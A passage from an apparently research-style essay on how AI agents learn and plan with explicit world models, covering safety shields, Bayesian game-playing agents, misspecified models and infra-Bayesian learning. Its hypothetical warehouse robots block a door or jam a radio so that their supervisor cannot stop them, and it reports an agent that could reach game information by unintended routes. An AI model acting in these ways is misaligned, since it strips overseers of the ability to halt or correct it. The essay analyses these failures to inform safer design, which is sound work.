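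Now suppose the person walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second. At a distance of two metres, the condition allows the gap to close at no more than 0.5 metres per second, so the robot has to back away at 0.5 or faster. A layer whose model treats people as stationary would let the robot approach at up to 0.5. The gap could then close at 1.5 metres per second, three times the allowed speed, even though the layer's calculation was correct for its model. The example assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. A heavy robot needs an h that includes its stopping distance.

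Both kinds of layer need accurate information about the state, and a second layer helps most when it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. A shield that used Uber's labels and predictions in Tempe would also have treated the pedestrian as a stationary "other" object. Volvo's braking system offered better protection partly because it detected pedestrians independently.

### Today's driverless cars

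Waymo's driverless cars combine explicit representations with learned ones. They use detailed maps that the company prepares in advance and track other road users as separate objects, while neural networks do much of the detection and prediction of those objects' movements. The cars' safety record reflects the whole system, so it cannot show whether hand-written structure made the cars safer.

In Waymo's own published comparisons, its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The cars have clearly moved far beyond the prepared conditions in which Shakey worked.

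The cars still handle some situations badly, and Waymo has recalled their software several times. A car might drive into a construction zone because its map is out of date, because a network fails to recognise the cones, or because its planner misjudges what other vehicles are doing. These faults lie in different parts of the system, so a mistake is evidence against hand-written models only if investigators trace it to such a model.

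### From accidents to deliberate strategies

Whether a failure does harm depends a good deal on what the machine does when its model stops matching the world. Shakey was slow, and it halted when it touched something. A mathematical comparison revealed the conflicts in ACAS X's advice without putting anyone at risk. Uber's car was travelling at over 40 miles per hour, and its software first treated the unknown object as harmless and then delayed braking. Even stopping can be dangerous on a freeway, so the response has to suit the setting. It also has to work when the main model is wrong.

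The machines in these cases came across gaps in their models by chance. A planner that gains from a gap will search for it. If a flaw matters on one trip in 50,000, a fleet that meets it by chance will make about 50,000 trips, on average, before the flaw causes trouble, and the fleet's safety record may look excellent until then. A planner that scores higher by using the flaw could find it in its first search and use it on every trip. Millions of safe miles are good evidence about ordinary driving, but much weaker evidence about a planner that benefits from creating unusual situations.

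A shield's guarantee carries over better because it does not depend on the controller's goals. If the real world stays within the listed possibilities and the sensors report the state correctly, the shield blocks an unsafe action whether the controller chose it by mistake or on purpose. But the shield enforces only its safety specification, so a warehouse robot whose shield prevents collisions could still drive slowly to the door and park there, keeping its supervisor out.

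## How well do agents with structured Bayesian models learn and plan?

Shakey's programmers wrote most of its world model by hand, and Uber's engineers chose their four categories of object in advance. People can instead write only the general form of a model, such as a world of objects that affect each other when they touch, and let the agent learn the details. Researchers have tested this approach mostly in video games, where an agent can start again after a mistake and people can play the same games for comparison.

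### Learning which model is right

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior probability for each model it considers. Every observation then raises the probability of the models that predicted it well and lowers the probability of the others:

p(θ | data) ∝ p(data | θ) × p(θ)

Here θ is one complete model, p(θ) is its prior probability, and p(data | θ) is how probable the observations would be if θ were true. The symbol ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. Bayesian reinforcement learning combines this update with planning.

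Suppose the warehouse robot finds a shortcut behind a curtain. The shortcut may be usually clear, in which case the robot gets through on 90% of trips, or usually cluttered, in which case it gets through on 30%. The robot starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of 0.5. After one successful trip, the probability of "usually clear" rises to 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75. If the next trip fails, it drops to 0.75 × 0.1 / (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 0.3.

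The robot can also plan to learn. Suppose a successful trip through the curtain delivers one parcel, and the long way delivers an average of 0.65 parcels in the same time. Before its first trip, the robot expects 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 parcels from the shortcut, so if it has time for only one trip, it goes the long way. With time for ten trips, it does better to try the shortcut first. If it gets through, it expects 0.75 parcels per trip and keeps using the shortcut. If it doesn't, it expects only 0.375 and goes back to the long way. The expected total is 0.6 + 9 × (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.65) = 6.99 parcels, compared with 6.5 if it never tries the shortcut.

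This robot makes the trial trip without being explicitly programmed to explore, because the information it gains raises its expected reward. It would make the same trip even if the clutter were sometimes a person, unless its reward or a separate checker took people into account.

The exact calculation is rarely feasible, so practical agents simplify, for example by planning only in the most probable model and treating gaining information as an extra goal.

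### How structure cuts down the possibilities

Even if every action in the warehouse had a fixed result, an action could take the robot from each of its 1,600 states to any of the 1,600. That makes 1,600^1,600 possible models of a single action, a number with more than 5,000 digits. If the robot starts out thinking all of them equally likely, it learns nothing about an action's result in one state from trying it in another.

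In a model built from objects and relations, a rule such as "boxes block robots" covers every box on every square, so one collision is evidence about all of them. Factored dynamics, in which each object's next state depends on only a few others, let the agent learn the rules separately. The language used in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) can describe more than 3.6 × 10^37 games with ten classes of object, but ten classes form only 55 pairs, counting each class with itself. If a pair always interacts in the same way, the agent can learn much of its rule from a single contact.

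How much less data an agent needs with a structured Bayesian model depends on the model's assumptions. Suppose a robot's model assumes that boxes that look alike move alike. After seeing one box slide, the robot will expect them all to slide, even if some are bolted to the floor. More observations can't correct this assumption if every model in the prior shares it, because Bayesian updating only reweights the models in the prior.

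### EMPA

Tsividis and colleagues called their agent EMPA, for Exploring, Modeling and Planning Agent. They gave it most of the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), which describes simple arcade games in three parts:

- **Objects.** Each class of object has a type, such as one that stays still, moves at random, flies in a straight line, or chases something.
- **Interactions.** When two objects touch, one of 14 kinds of event can follow, such as destroying or collecting. A rule may have a condition, for example that the player must be carrying a key.
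- **Endings.** The player wins or loses when the number of objects in some class reaches zero.

At each step, EMPA received a list of the objects, their locations and the events between them, so it did not have to interpret images. To save computing time, its designers also told it which object it controlled and which were walls. The competition games were written in VGDL, and the researchers made the other games in a similar style, so the prior suited the test unusually well. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work in environments that fit its assumptions less closely.

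All descriptions start equally probable. A description loses most of its probability when something happens that its rules don't explain, or when something they predict doesn't happen. If a rule EMPA has learned stops working, the agent looks for a condition that would explain why, such as the missing key.

EMPA explores by trying to make objects touch if it has not yet seen contact between their classes. When the items it carries change, it touches things again. Once it learns that objects of some class can disappear, it tries to remove every object of that class, in case that ends the game.

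EMPA plans by simulating sequences of moves in its most probable description of the game. It adds reward for partial progress, such as collecting one of five diamonds, and for getting closer to the next diamond. It makes a new plan if it or a dangerous object nearby ends up somewhere unexpected.

The test used 90 games, of which 27 were basic designs and the rest variants. Twenty people played each game, with plain coloured blocks in place of pictures so that nobody could guess that a key was a key. The researchers scored learning efficiency as

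(levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of human efficiency, in either direction, on 79 of the 90 games. DDQN, a standard deep-learning agent, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game called Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps. DDQN took 250,000 steps to solve two levels and had not solved a third level after a million.

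DDQN started without built-in knowledge that the world contains objects, so the two agents did not learn from the same starting point. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge this and present the gap between the agents as a measure of how much built-in knowledge helps.

They also removed parts of EMPA one at a time. When it explored at random instead of deliberately seeking contacts, it failed badly on games that require several steps in the right order before any reward. Without the rewards for partial progress, or without the rule for discarding unpromising states, it could not win a single level of some games. EMPA's results therefore depended on hand-written rules for exploring and planning as well as on its model. It was also slow, and the researchers allowed it up to 24 hours of computing per game.

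### AXIOM

*AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent of the same name that contains no neural network and finds the objects in the picture for itself. Its designers assumed that a scene is made of objects with a position, a colour and a size, that objects move in stretches of simple motion such as falling or sliding, and that each is affected mainly by whatever is closest to it. AXIOM learns from the game how many objects and types there are, how they move, and what happens when they meet. It adds a new component when none of its existing ones explains an observation, and every 500 frames it tries to merge components that do the same job.

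AXIOM plans by active inference, a framework from neuroscience that scores plans by expected reward plus expected information. According to *Sophisticated Learning* (2023), active inference matches Bayesian reinforcement learning when the information term, which drives exploration, is removed.

AXIOM and two deep-learning agents, BBF and DreamerV3, each had 10,000 steps to learn each of ten simple games. AXIOM had the highest average total score in six games and tied for the highest in two. It came last in the other two, Cross and Drive, although the paper describes its results as better or on par in every game. The table shows five of the games.

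| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without the information goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |

AXIOM's average score was higher without its information goal in eight of the ten games, though many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The goal helped in Bounce, but elsewhere it led the agent into informative situations where it lost points.

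In another test, the researchers changed the objects' colours halfway through a game. AXIOM classified the recoloured objects as new types and had to relearn their behaviour. It recovered faster when the researchers set it to identify objects by shape, which they could do because they knew what each part of the model represented.

### Letting language models write the rules

VGDL can only express rules about two objects touching. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning*, avoided this limit by having a language model, GPT-4o, write the detailed rules in Python. People still wrote the upper level of the model, a set of abstract actions such as "move to", each with preconditions and effects like a STRIPS operator. The agent, TheoryCoder, plans with the abstract actions first and then uses the Python program to find the individual moves. When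 the program makes a wrong prediction, TheoryCoder gives GPT-4o the prediction and the actual result, and GPT-4o writes a correction.

Instead of using Bayesian inference, TheoryCoder keeps one program as its guess and revises it. It has no probability to indicate how far to trust that program.

TheoryCoder solved all 39 levels of four puzzle games with 11 calls to the language model. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that planned directly, solved 22 levels with 132 calls. People had given TheoryCoder, but not o1, abstractions suited to each game. But when the researchers gave o1 the true rules of one game and an outline of the winning plan, it solved nine of that game's 13 levels instead of eight. In TheoryCoder's hardest level, pushing a rock into a pool of "goop" makes both disappear. GPT-4o first wrote a rule that removed only the rock. It took four attempts to get the program right, one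 of which changed something irrelevant.

One program for a whole game is hard to write and to repair. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, had a language model write hundreds of small programs, each covering one regularity, such as "touching a skull kills the player". The system combines their predictions by multiplying them:

p(next) ∝ p₁(next)^θ₁ × p₂(next)^θ₂ × …

The system fits the weights θ to the observations. Suppose one program gives a ball an 80% chance of going left and has a weight of 1, while another gives it a 40% chance and has a weight of 0.5. The combined chance is about 77%, close to the first program's figure. The system deletes programs whose weights fall too low.

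PoE-World learned from a demonstration lasting less than a minute, followed by up to 3,000 steps of play. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game famous for its rare rewards, it was the only method tested that collected the first key. PPO, a standard deep-learning method, never did so in 20 million steps. In Pong, where games go to 21, PoE-World lost by an average of 12 points. PPO lost by 21 after 100,000 steps but won by 17 after 20 million. The researchers had to fix the object-detection software by hand for each game, so they could not run the system on the whole Atari collection.

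OneLife, the system in *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), learns without a demonstration. A language model explores a survival game for one episode, with no goal except to discover how the game works. A language model then writes small laws, each with a condition for when it applies, and the system adjusts a law's weight only on steps where that law made a prediction. The researchers rebuilt the game so that its complete state was available as text.

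OneLife had to pick out the true next state from a set in which every other state was impossible, such as one where the player has made a pickaxe without the materials. It ranked the true state first 18.7% of the time, compared with 10.8% for PoE-World's way of setting weights and 8.5% for random guessing.

OneLife still chose the better of two ready-made plans in each of three scenarios. In one, the player can fight zombies immediately or make a sword first. The true scores were 1 and 2, and OneLife predicted 1.67 and 2.03. It ranked the plans correctly but overestimated the worse one's score by two thirds. With errors like this, a search through thousands of plans would favor those with overestimated scores.

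In *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents*, Ahmed, Irie and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the abstract actions as well. Their agent, TheoryCoder-2, gets a prompt with a toy example and a series of increasingly hard tasks, and GPT-4o writes the rest. In a set of rooms where the agent has to combine picking up keys with unlocking doors, TheoryCoder-2 solved two of three layouts, and no other agent solved more than one. No agent solved the remaining layout.

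The accuracy of GPT-4o's programs depended on how people labelled the doors. When the game's text called them "open_door" and "closed_door", GPT-4o wrote programs with errors, such as a rule that a door vanishes from the list once it opens. The programs were consistently correct when the text instead listed each door as an object that could be closed or locked.

| System | People supplied | A language model wrote | The system fitted |
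|---|---|---|---|
| EMPA | Description language, object list, rules for exploring and planning | Nothing | Object types, contact rules, endings |
| AXIOM | Assumptions about objects and motion | Nothing | Objects, motions, interactions |
| TheoryCoder | Abstract actions and their conditions | Detailed rules | Nothing |
| PoE-World | Demonstration, repaired object detector | Hundreds of small programs | Weights |
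| OneLife | Complete game state as text | Laws | Weights |
| TheoryCoder-2 | Prompt, toy example, order of tasks | Abstract actions and detailed rules | Nothing |

The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) points out that people can inspect, replay and verify a model written as code. But they could still miss mistakes in a long program, and PoE-World's can run to more than 4,000 lines.

### The bitter lesson

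In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton argued that building human knowledge into AI systems helps at first but holds them back later. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers who used general methods (search and learning) with far more computing power eventually outperformed those who built in their own understanding of the problem.

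Pong followed this pattern. The hand-structured system was ahead at 100,000 steps but well behind at 20 million. The deep-learning agents compared with AXIOM also kept improving after the test's 10,000 steps. AXIOM did better in nine of the ten games when its designers set by hand how close two objects must be to interact, but they had to tune that distance for each game. Montezuma's Revenge is so far an exception to the pattern, at least for PPO.

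*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest comparison, between EMPA and eight large reasoning models, which are language models trained to reason at length before they answer. All of them played games from EMPA's own family. The best reasoning model, DeepSeek V3.2, solved 65% of levels, compared with 64% for EMPA, 75% for people and 28% for DDQN. The reasoning models had no list of possible rules and no simulator, and they did not train on the games. Seven of the eight were also closer than EMPA to people in the number of steps they took to win a level for the first time.

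EMPA kept an advantage after the first win. It needed a median of 34 steps to win the same level again, close to the human figure of 32, while the reasoning models needed 45 to 88. Some of these models replayed their first winning route even after describing a shorter one.

The reasoning models also had help. Their prompt explained in general terms how such games work, and at each step a text listed every object by colour and position, so the models did not have to identify the objects themselves. They may also have read about similar games in training. But the smallest model solved only 11% of levels, so the text format alone does not explain the result. Most of what EMPA's designers wrote by hand was still unnecessary for models that had learned enough elsewhere.

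Newer work tests whether an agent needs an explicit model at all. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a GPT-5.5 agent that writes a Python model of each game, checks the model against all its past observations, and plans in it before acting. With no game-specific code or hints, the agent fully solved 15 of the 25 public games in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. In the follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models…?* (2026), GPT-5.5 agents that kept plain-text notes scored higher than those that had to write a model in a format of their choice. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest effort setting, completed the public games efficiently even without being required to write a model. Requiring it to write one and check it against past observations still raised its score and let it succeed with less effort.

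Search in an explicit model can still beat a language model's own judgement. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), a language model wrote a program for the rules of Connect Four. A standard search algorithm planning in that program beat the same language model, playing directly, by 29 games to 1. But some recent agents use models without planning in them. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues had coding agents read a game's source code and write the rules for acting directly. The controllers in *Code to Control* (2026) also choose actions without simulating anything first. In *Schema* (2026), the language model decides when to revise its theory of the environment, when to test it, and when to plan with it.

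Sutton counted search among the general methods that work best in the long run, so an agent that searches in an explicit model is consistent with his bitter lesson. Since EMPA, the hand-written part of the model has lost ground. This complicates the safety proposals, because designers can cut the link from the door to the supervisor only if they control that part of the model. A coding agent that writes its own model could put the link back.

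Sutton's argument is about performance, though. The designers who cut the link accepted 8.5 parcels instead of 9 to keep the door clear. A faster robot that kept the link would not prove them wrong, but it would give their competitors a reason to keep it too.

### Did anyone measure danger?

These results are evidence about competence and brittleness. They bear on safety only indirectly, because none of them shows how often an agent chose a dangerous strategy or damaged something that its score didn't measure.

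Tsividis and colleagues came closest to measuring safety when they counted how often each player touched objects that end the game. People and EMPA did so a handful of times, while DDQN did so hundreds or thousands of times. An agent that needs fewer accidents to learn is clearly preferable, but these accidents hurt only the player, and the score already counted them. EMPA also learns that something is deadly by touching it, and it tries to remove every object of a class to see whether the game ends. A game can be restarted after a fatal mistake, but a warehouse robot that explored the same way would run into a person to learn the result.

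TheoryCoder's designers wrote conditions to prevent unwanted effects. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes into holes, they had to add "no boxes stuck" to the action for storing a box. Without it, the agent could store one box while getting another permanently stuck in a corner. In another game, they specified that the agent must not drop a key near a door. The language model that planned directly had trouble with this and blocked the doorway.

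Both conditions protect the agent's own task, since a stuck box loses the game and a blocked doorway shuts the agent out of the next room. But a blocked doorway keeps the warehouse robot working, so failed deliveries would never reveal the missing condition to its designers. Nothing would prompt a language model to add the condition either, if it revised the rules only after wrong predictions.

The ARC-AGI-3 researchers checked whether their agent could get information about the games by unintended routes, because it had broad access to the computer it ran on. Earlier versions of their set-up had been vulnerable to this, and they closed the leaks they found. The agent's Python model covered only the game, but this did not stop the agent from using the computer, because the language model that wrote the Python model could act on the computer as well.

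Researchers could measure side effects in the same games by adding fragile objects that don't affect the score and counting how many each agent breaks. EMPA would probably break at least one of every kind, because it has to touch objects to learn what they do.

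## What happens when the agent needs concepts its designers did not write?

EMPA could learn only the games that its description language could express. A robot that works in a warehouse for ten years will meet things its designers never thought of, such as forklifts, delivery drones, and contractors who carry their own stop buttons. It will keep mispredicting these things unless it can add variables to its model. But as it adds variables, the hand-written ones become a smaller part of the model, and safety measures that refer to them may stop working.

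### A second concept of a person

In 2021, Koen Holtman argued about this online with Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems that would learn much as the brain does. Holtman wrote that combining hand-written and learned pieces in one model is almost routine software engineering. Programmers draw a causal graph, and for each node they either write the function themselves or train it on data. In Holtman's view, makers of industrial robots had never stopped doing this, and theorists who assumed that an advanced system would learn its whole model from scratch were following a fashion.

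Byrnes made the assumption for a different reason, which was that the brain's cortex seems to learn from scratch and people may well build AI along similar lines. Byrnes also doubted that programmers could supply a node for everything a robot will ever need to think about. The robot has to add its own, perhaps for a chess tactic it has just invented or a piece of Styrofoam stuck to its leg. Only the programmers' nodes have labels. The robot may ignore a labelled node because its own concept predicts better, or use it for the wrong things.

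Byrnes worried most about a hand-written model of humans, to which designers might attach motives such as concern for people's welfare. An agent that applied this model to teddy bears would trade off people's welfare against the bears'. An agent that built its own unlabelled concept of humans, as it would for a complicated machine, could predict people without using the hand-written model. The motives attached to that model would then have no effect on how the agent treated people.

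Suppose the warehouse robot loses 100 points if it hits anything its hand-written "person" variable covers. Over the years it learns a new variable, N17, for upright things that wander between the aisles. The robot predicts movements better with N17, so it uses N17 to plan routes. It classifies a worker in a bulky cold-store jacket as N17 but not as a person. The robot can predict that it will hit this worker, but it would lose no points for the collision.

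A duplicate can also undo the effect of the designers' cut between the door and the supervisor. If the robot learns a new variable for "whatever comes through the door and stops me", that variable depends on the door and affects the robot's mode. The robot once again has a reason to block the door, even though no one has restored the arrow the designers deleted.

### What large nodes solve

Holtman replied that Byrnes was picturing the wrong kind of graph. In Holtman's diagrams, a single node usually represents a huge part of the world at one moment, and everything the agent learns goes into the function that predicts the next state. Designers can edit the arrows between these nodes without decoding the function. Byrnes answered that the design had been confusing on a first reading because it was hard to see how it dealt with this problem, and the exchange ended there.

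The reply does answer the objection that programmers would need millions of nodes, because a robot that discovers forklifts updates its prediction function without changing the diagram. Holtman's approach also suits signals that reach the agent through a known wire, such as those from the stop button and the input terminal. Designers built both, so they can find these signals whatever concepts the agent has learned.

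People have no such wire, so a penalty for hurting them needs a detector that picks them out inside the large node. A hand-written detector may respond to teddy bears, and if the agent learns the detector, somebody has to find out what it responds to. Holtman was trying to make an agent indifferent to a button, while Byrnes wanted one that cares about people, which is harder to achieve without looking inside the learned function. Holtman's original paper also sets aside the risk that an agent mispredicts the results of its actions.

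The same paper distinguishes between a diagram that is a theory of a world and one that is a specification for it, which helps with deleted links. If someone playing the dice game throws two ones and writes down a score of 12, the score shows that a theory of the game is wrong, but under a specification the player has broken the rules. An edited planning world is a specification, so evidence that the supervisor really does come through the door is no reason to restore the deleted link. But this protects the edit only if the learning system has no other way to represent what the designers removed.

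### The closest wrong model

Designers could avoid duplicate concepts by fixing the ontology for good. The agent would then have to learn with models that are all wrong. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out what happens to a Bayesian learner in this position. As data accumulate, its probability concentrates on whichever models are closest to reality. Closeness here means relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

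D(p, θ) = Σ p(x) × ln( p(x) / p_θ(x) )

The sum runs over all outcomes x, p(x) is the real probability of x, and p_θ(x) is the probability that model θ assigns to x. D is zero for a perfect model and grows as the model assigns less probability to outcomes that often happen. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved a similar result for much more flexible models, under some technical conditions, in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*. Jewson (2026) points out in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that more observations reduce the influence of a bad prior but generally not that of a misspecified model.

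The formula contains no rewards, so the closest model can be a bad one to act on. Suppose the robot can take a narrow passage between two racks or a longer route that reliably earns 0.3 points. Its designers gave it two models of the passage, both wrong.

| | Gets through (1 point) | Turns back (0 points) | Hits someone (−40 points) | Expected points | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
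| Reality | 70% | 28% | 2% | −0.1 | 0 |
| "Quiet" model | 70% | 29.5% | 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.013 |
| "Busy" model | 50% | 48% | 2% | −0.3 | 0.085 |

The robot studies the records of a thousand trips that other robots made through the passage. A typical trip multiplies the odds in favour of the quiet model by about 1.07, so by the end the robot is practically certain of it. It takes the passage, expecting 0.5 points per trip, but averages −0.1 and hits someone about once in fifty trips. Using the busy model, it would have gone the long way. That model is exactly right about the accidents, but the robot rejects it because it is wrong about ordinary trips, which are far more common.

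Jewson describes methods that replace the logarithm in Bayes' rule with a loss suited to the task. If the robot instead compared the models by how well they predict its points, it would prefer the busy model, which is off by 0.2 points, to the quiet model, which is off by 0.6. This helps only with outcomes that affect the points. A worker whom no variable represents affects neither measure.

The learner's probabilities may also never converge. In an example from Berk, they keep shifting among the closest models. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) describes a learner that assumes a coin has a fixed bias, while the real sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After seven flips, the learner has seen five heads and puts the chance of another head at 6/9, or 67%. The next eight flips are all tails. At the end of every run, the learner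 again favors the side that is about to stop coming up, and it stays wrong for longer each time.

### When the agent's actions choose the data

An agent's own actions also affect which wrong model fits best. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2014) studied agents that act on their best-fitting model, while their actions determine the data that the model is fitted to. In equilibrium, the agent's action is optimal given its belief, and its belief is the model, among those available to it, that best fits the outcomes of that action.

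Suppose the robot earns 1 point for a slow trip and 2 for a fast one. It loses 20 points if it hits someone at high speed, but none if it hits someone at low speed. People have time to step away from a slow robot, so it hits someone on 1% of slow trips and 10% of fast ones. Fast trips therefore average 2 − 0.1 × 20 = 0 points, and the robot should always go slowly. But its designers drew no arrow from the robot's speed to what people do, so its model has one collision rate for both speeds. In that model, fast trips score higher on average than slow ones whenever the rate is below 5%.

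When the robot drives slowly, its estimate of the rate falls below 5% and it speeds up. The collisions that follow push the estimate back above 5%, and it slows down. In the long run the estimate settles at 5%, and the robot drives fast on four out of nine trips. This is an equilibrium in Esponda and Pouzo's sense, because at 5% the two speeds look equally good to the robot, and 5% is the best fit to the mixture of trips. Collecting more data this way never reveals the missing arrow.

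According to *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026), in many problems, if a short-sighted learner settles on one action, that action must belong to such an equilibrium. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) extends the idea to worlds whose state changes over time. It gives the example of a monopolist who does not realise that today's sales affect tomorrow's demand. An agent is in the same position if its designers deliberately remove a causal link from its model and let it learn everything else.

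### When updating itself goes wrong

The robot in the passage example found the closest model, but Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, showed that a Bayesian learner can move away from the closest model. They generated each data point by tossing a fair coin. On heads, they picked a random x between −1 and 1 and set y to random noise around zero. On tails, they set both x and y to zero. The learner had to predict y from x, using curves ranging from a flat line to polynomials of degree 50.

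The options included the flat line y = 0, which was the closest in relative entropy and also made the best predictions. The learner's only wrong assumption was that the noise is equally large everywhere, when half the points had none. With 100 data points, it still favored complicated, wiggly curves and predicted badly. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at zero, which lay exactly on the right line, it did very well.

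A Bayesian learner predicts with a weighted average of its models, and that average can behave differently from every model in it. An average of many wiggly curves that agree at zero and disagree elsewhere can imitate noise that vanishes at zero, which no single curve in the set can do. The average therefore gets a better logarithmic score than the flat line, even though the curves in it are worse at predicting y.

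Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to learn more slowly:

p(θ | data) ∝ p(data | θ)^η × p(θ)

With η at 1, this is Bayes' rule, and with η at 0 the learner ignores the data. The paper's algorithm, SafeBayes, picks the η at which individual models drawn from the posterior would have best predicted each new observation. It chose about 0.4 here and performed well. The paper leaves open how often the problem occurs in real data. In one variant of the experiment, the ordinary learner recovered, but only after vastly more data than a correct model would need. The experiment suggests that when designers fix a robot's ontology, a small mistake in one assumption can ruin the robot's conclusions about something else.

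### Carrying a goal into a new ontology

If the agent is allowed to replace its ontology, its predictions can improve, but its goal may lose its meaning. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls it an ontological crisis when an agent's goal refers to things that its new model does not contain. For example, an agent that models the world with classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may have no clearly defined atoms, and it can't plan until the goal has a new definition.

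AIXI never has this problem because its goal refers only to a reward signal, which it receives in the same form whatever it learns. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the outside world, and an agent may manipulate a signal that only stands in for it. The alternative is to translate the goal into the agent's new concepts.

De Blanc's method works on models with a finite list of hidden states and tables for what each action does and what the sensors show. It has four steps:

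1. Set up a map, φ, that gives each new state a probability of corresponding to each old state, and a second map that goes the other way.
2. Test the maps by translating a new state into the old model, predicting the result of an action there, and translating the result back. Do the same in the other direction, and compare the sensor readings too.
3. Adjust both maps to make the total mismatch, measured by relative entropy, as small as possible.
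4. Value each new state at the average value of the old states it corresponds to, weighted by φ.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that there are five positions. A simple search program found several possible maps from the new positions to the old ones. The best map from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle positions. The right-hand end of the new corridor gets a value of 1 and every other position gets 0, as most people would expect. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the same map would give that position a value of 1 and the new middle position about 0.5.

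De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It does not scale to large ontologies, and it assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors. De Blanc's program has also not dealt with anything like a change from classical to quantum physics.

The method also matches states by what they predict, which may not be what the designers cared about. Suppose the warehouse robot's designers want the supervisor to be able to stop it, so they deduct four points whenever the supervisor is outside and the door is blocked. The robot then learns that the supervisor can also stop it by radio. A new state in which the door is clear but the robot has jammed the radio looks most like the old state "door clear, supervisor outside", which carried no penalty. The translation is faithful, but it gives the robot no reason to leave the radio alone.

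### Describing only part of the world

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel approach misspecification differently, with a theory called infra-Bayesianism that lets a hypothesis leave part of the world undescribed. Kosoy helped introduce the theory in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue that any set of models large enough to include an exact description of physics would be far too large to use. They give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but the people around it may react to what it did last week in ways the robot cannot predict.

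In their framework, a hypothesis gives each action a set of probability distributions over what the agent might observe. The observation may come from any distribution in the set, and from a different one each time. Like a robust planner, the agent looks for the action with the best worst case. For the narrow passage, one such hypothesis could be that the robot gets through between 50% and 70% of the time and hits someone at most 2% of the time. The real passage fits this hypothesis, although it fitted neither of the two exact models. The worst case is 0.5 − 0.02 × 40 = −0.3 points, so the robot goes the long way. If the real accident rate were only 0.5%, the robot would lose 0.2 points per trip by being this cautious.

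The agent starts with many such hypotheses and learns which of them hold, whereas a robust planner has a fixed set of models. The agent's regret is the difference between the reward that the best action guarantees under a true hypothesis and the reward the agent collects. Appel and Kosoy proved that in two important classes of problem, total regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T. A hundred times as many rounds therefore bring only about ten times as much regret, and the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. If several hypotheses are true, the agent does about as well as the most favourable one guarantees.

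Gelb illustrates the benefit with a bet. A predictor called Omega has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. It asks one of them, and the player wins $1.10 for a right answer and loses $1 for a wrong one. A Bayesian player who thinks Omega's choice is unrelated to the player's mistakes expects to gain 5 cents and accepts. But Omega can foresee the player's answers, and it picks a question the player will get wrong whenever there is one, which is three times out of four. The player therefore loses 47.5 cents on average (0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1). An infra-Bayesian player makes no assumption about how Omega chooses, finds that every bet has a negative worst case, and declines. This player does not need a model of Omega, which is useful when the other party is too complex to simulate.

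### What the guarantee costs

Appel and Kosoy's algorithms may need an impractical amount of computation. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a special case in which a learner runs in polynomial time and keeps regret to about √T over T rounds. Here the possible actions and outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking actions to average outcomes. The learner keeps a rough region of outcomes it has reason to expect, picks the action whose worst outcome in that region is best, and enlarges the region when results fall outside it. It doesn't have to learn about possibilities that never arise in its environment.

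Small changes, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the many-dimensional version of a triangle), make the problem NP-hard, which means nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. In most of these cases, finding the best action is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a case in which planning is easy but learning is hard.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind and measures its caution. The agent chose repeatedly between two options, one that earned a point 70% of the time and one that did so 30% of the time. In "risky" worlds, the 70% option also had a chance of losing 1,000 points.

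| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
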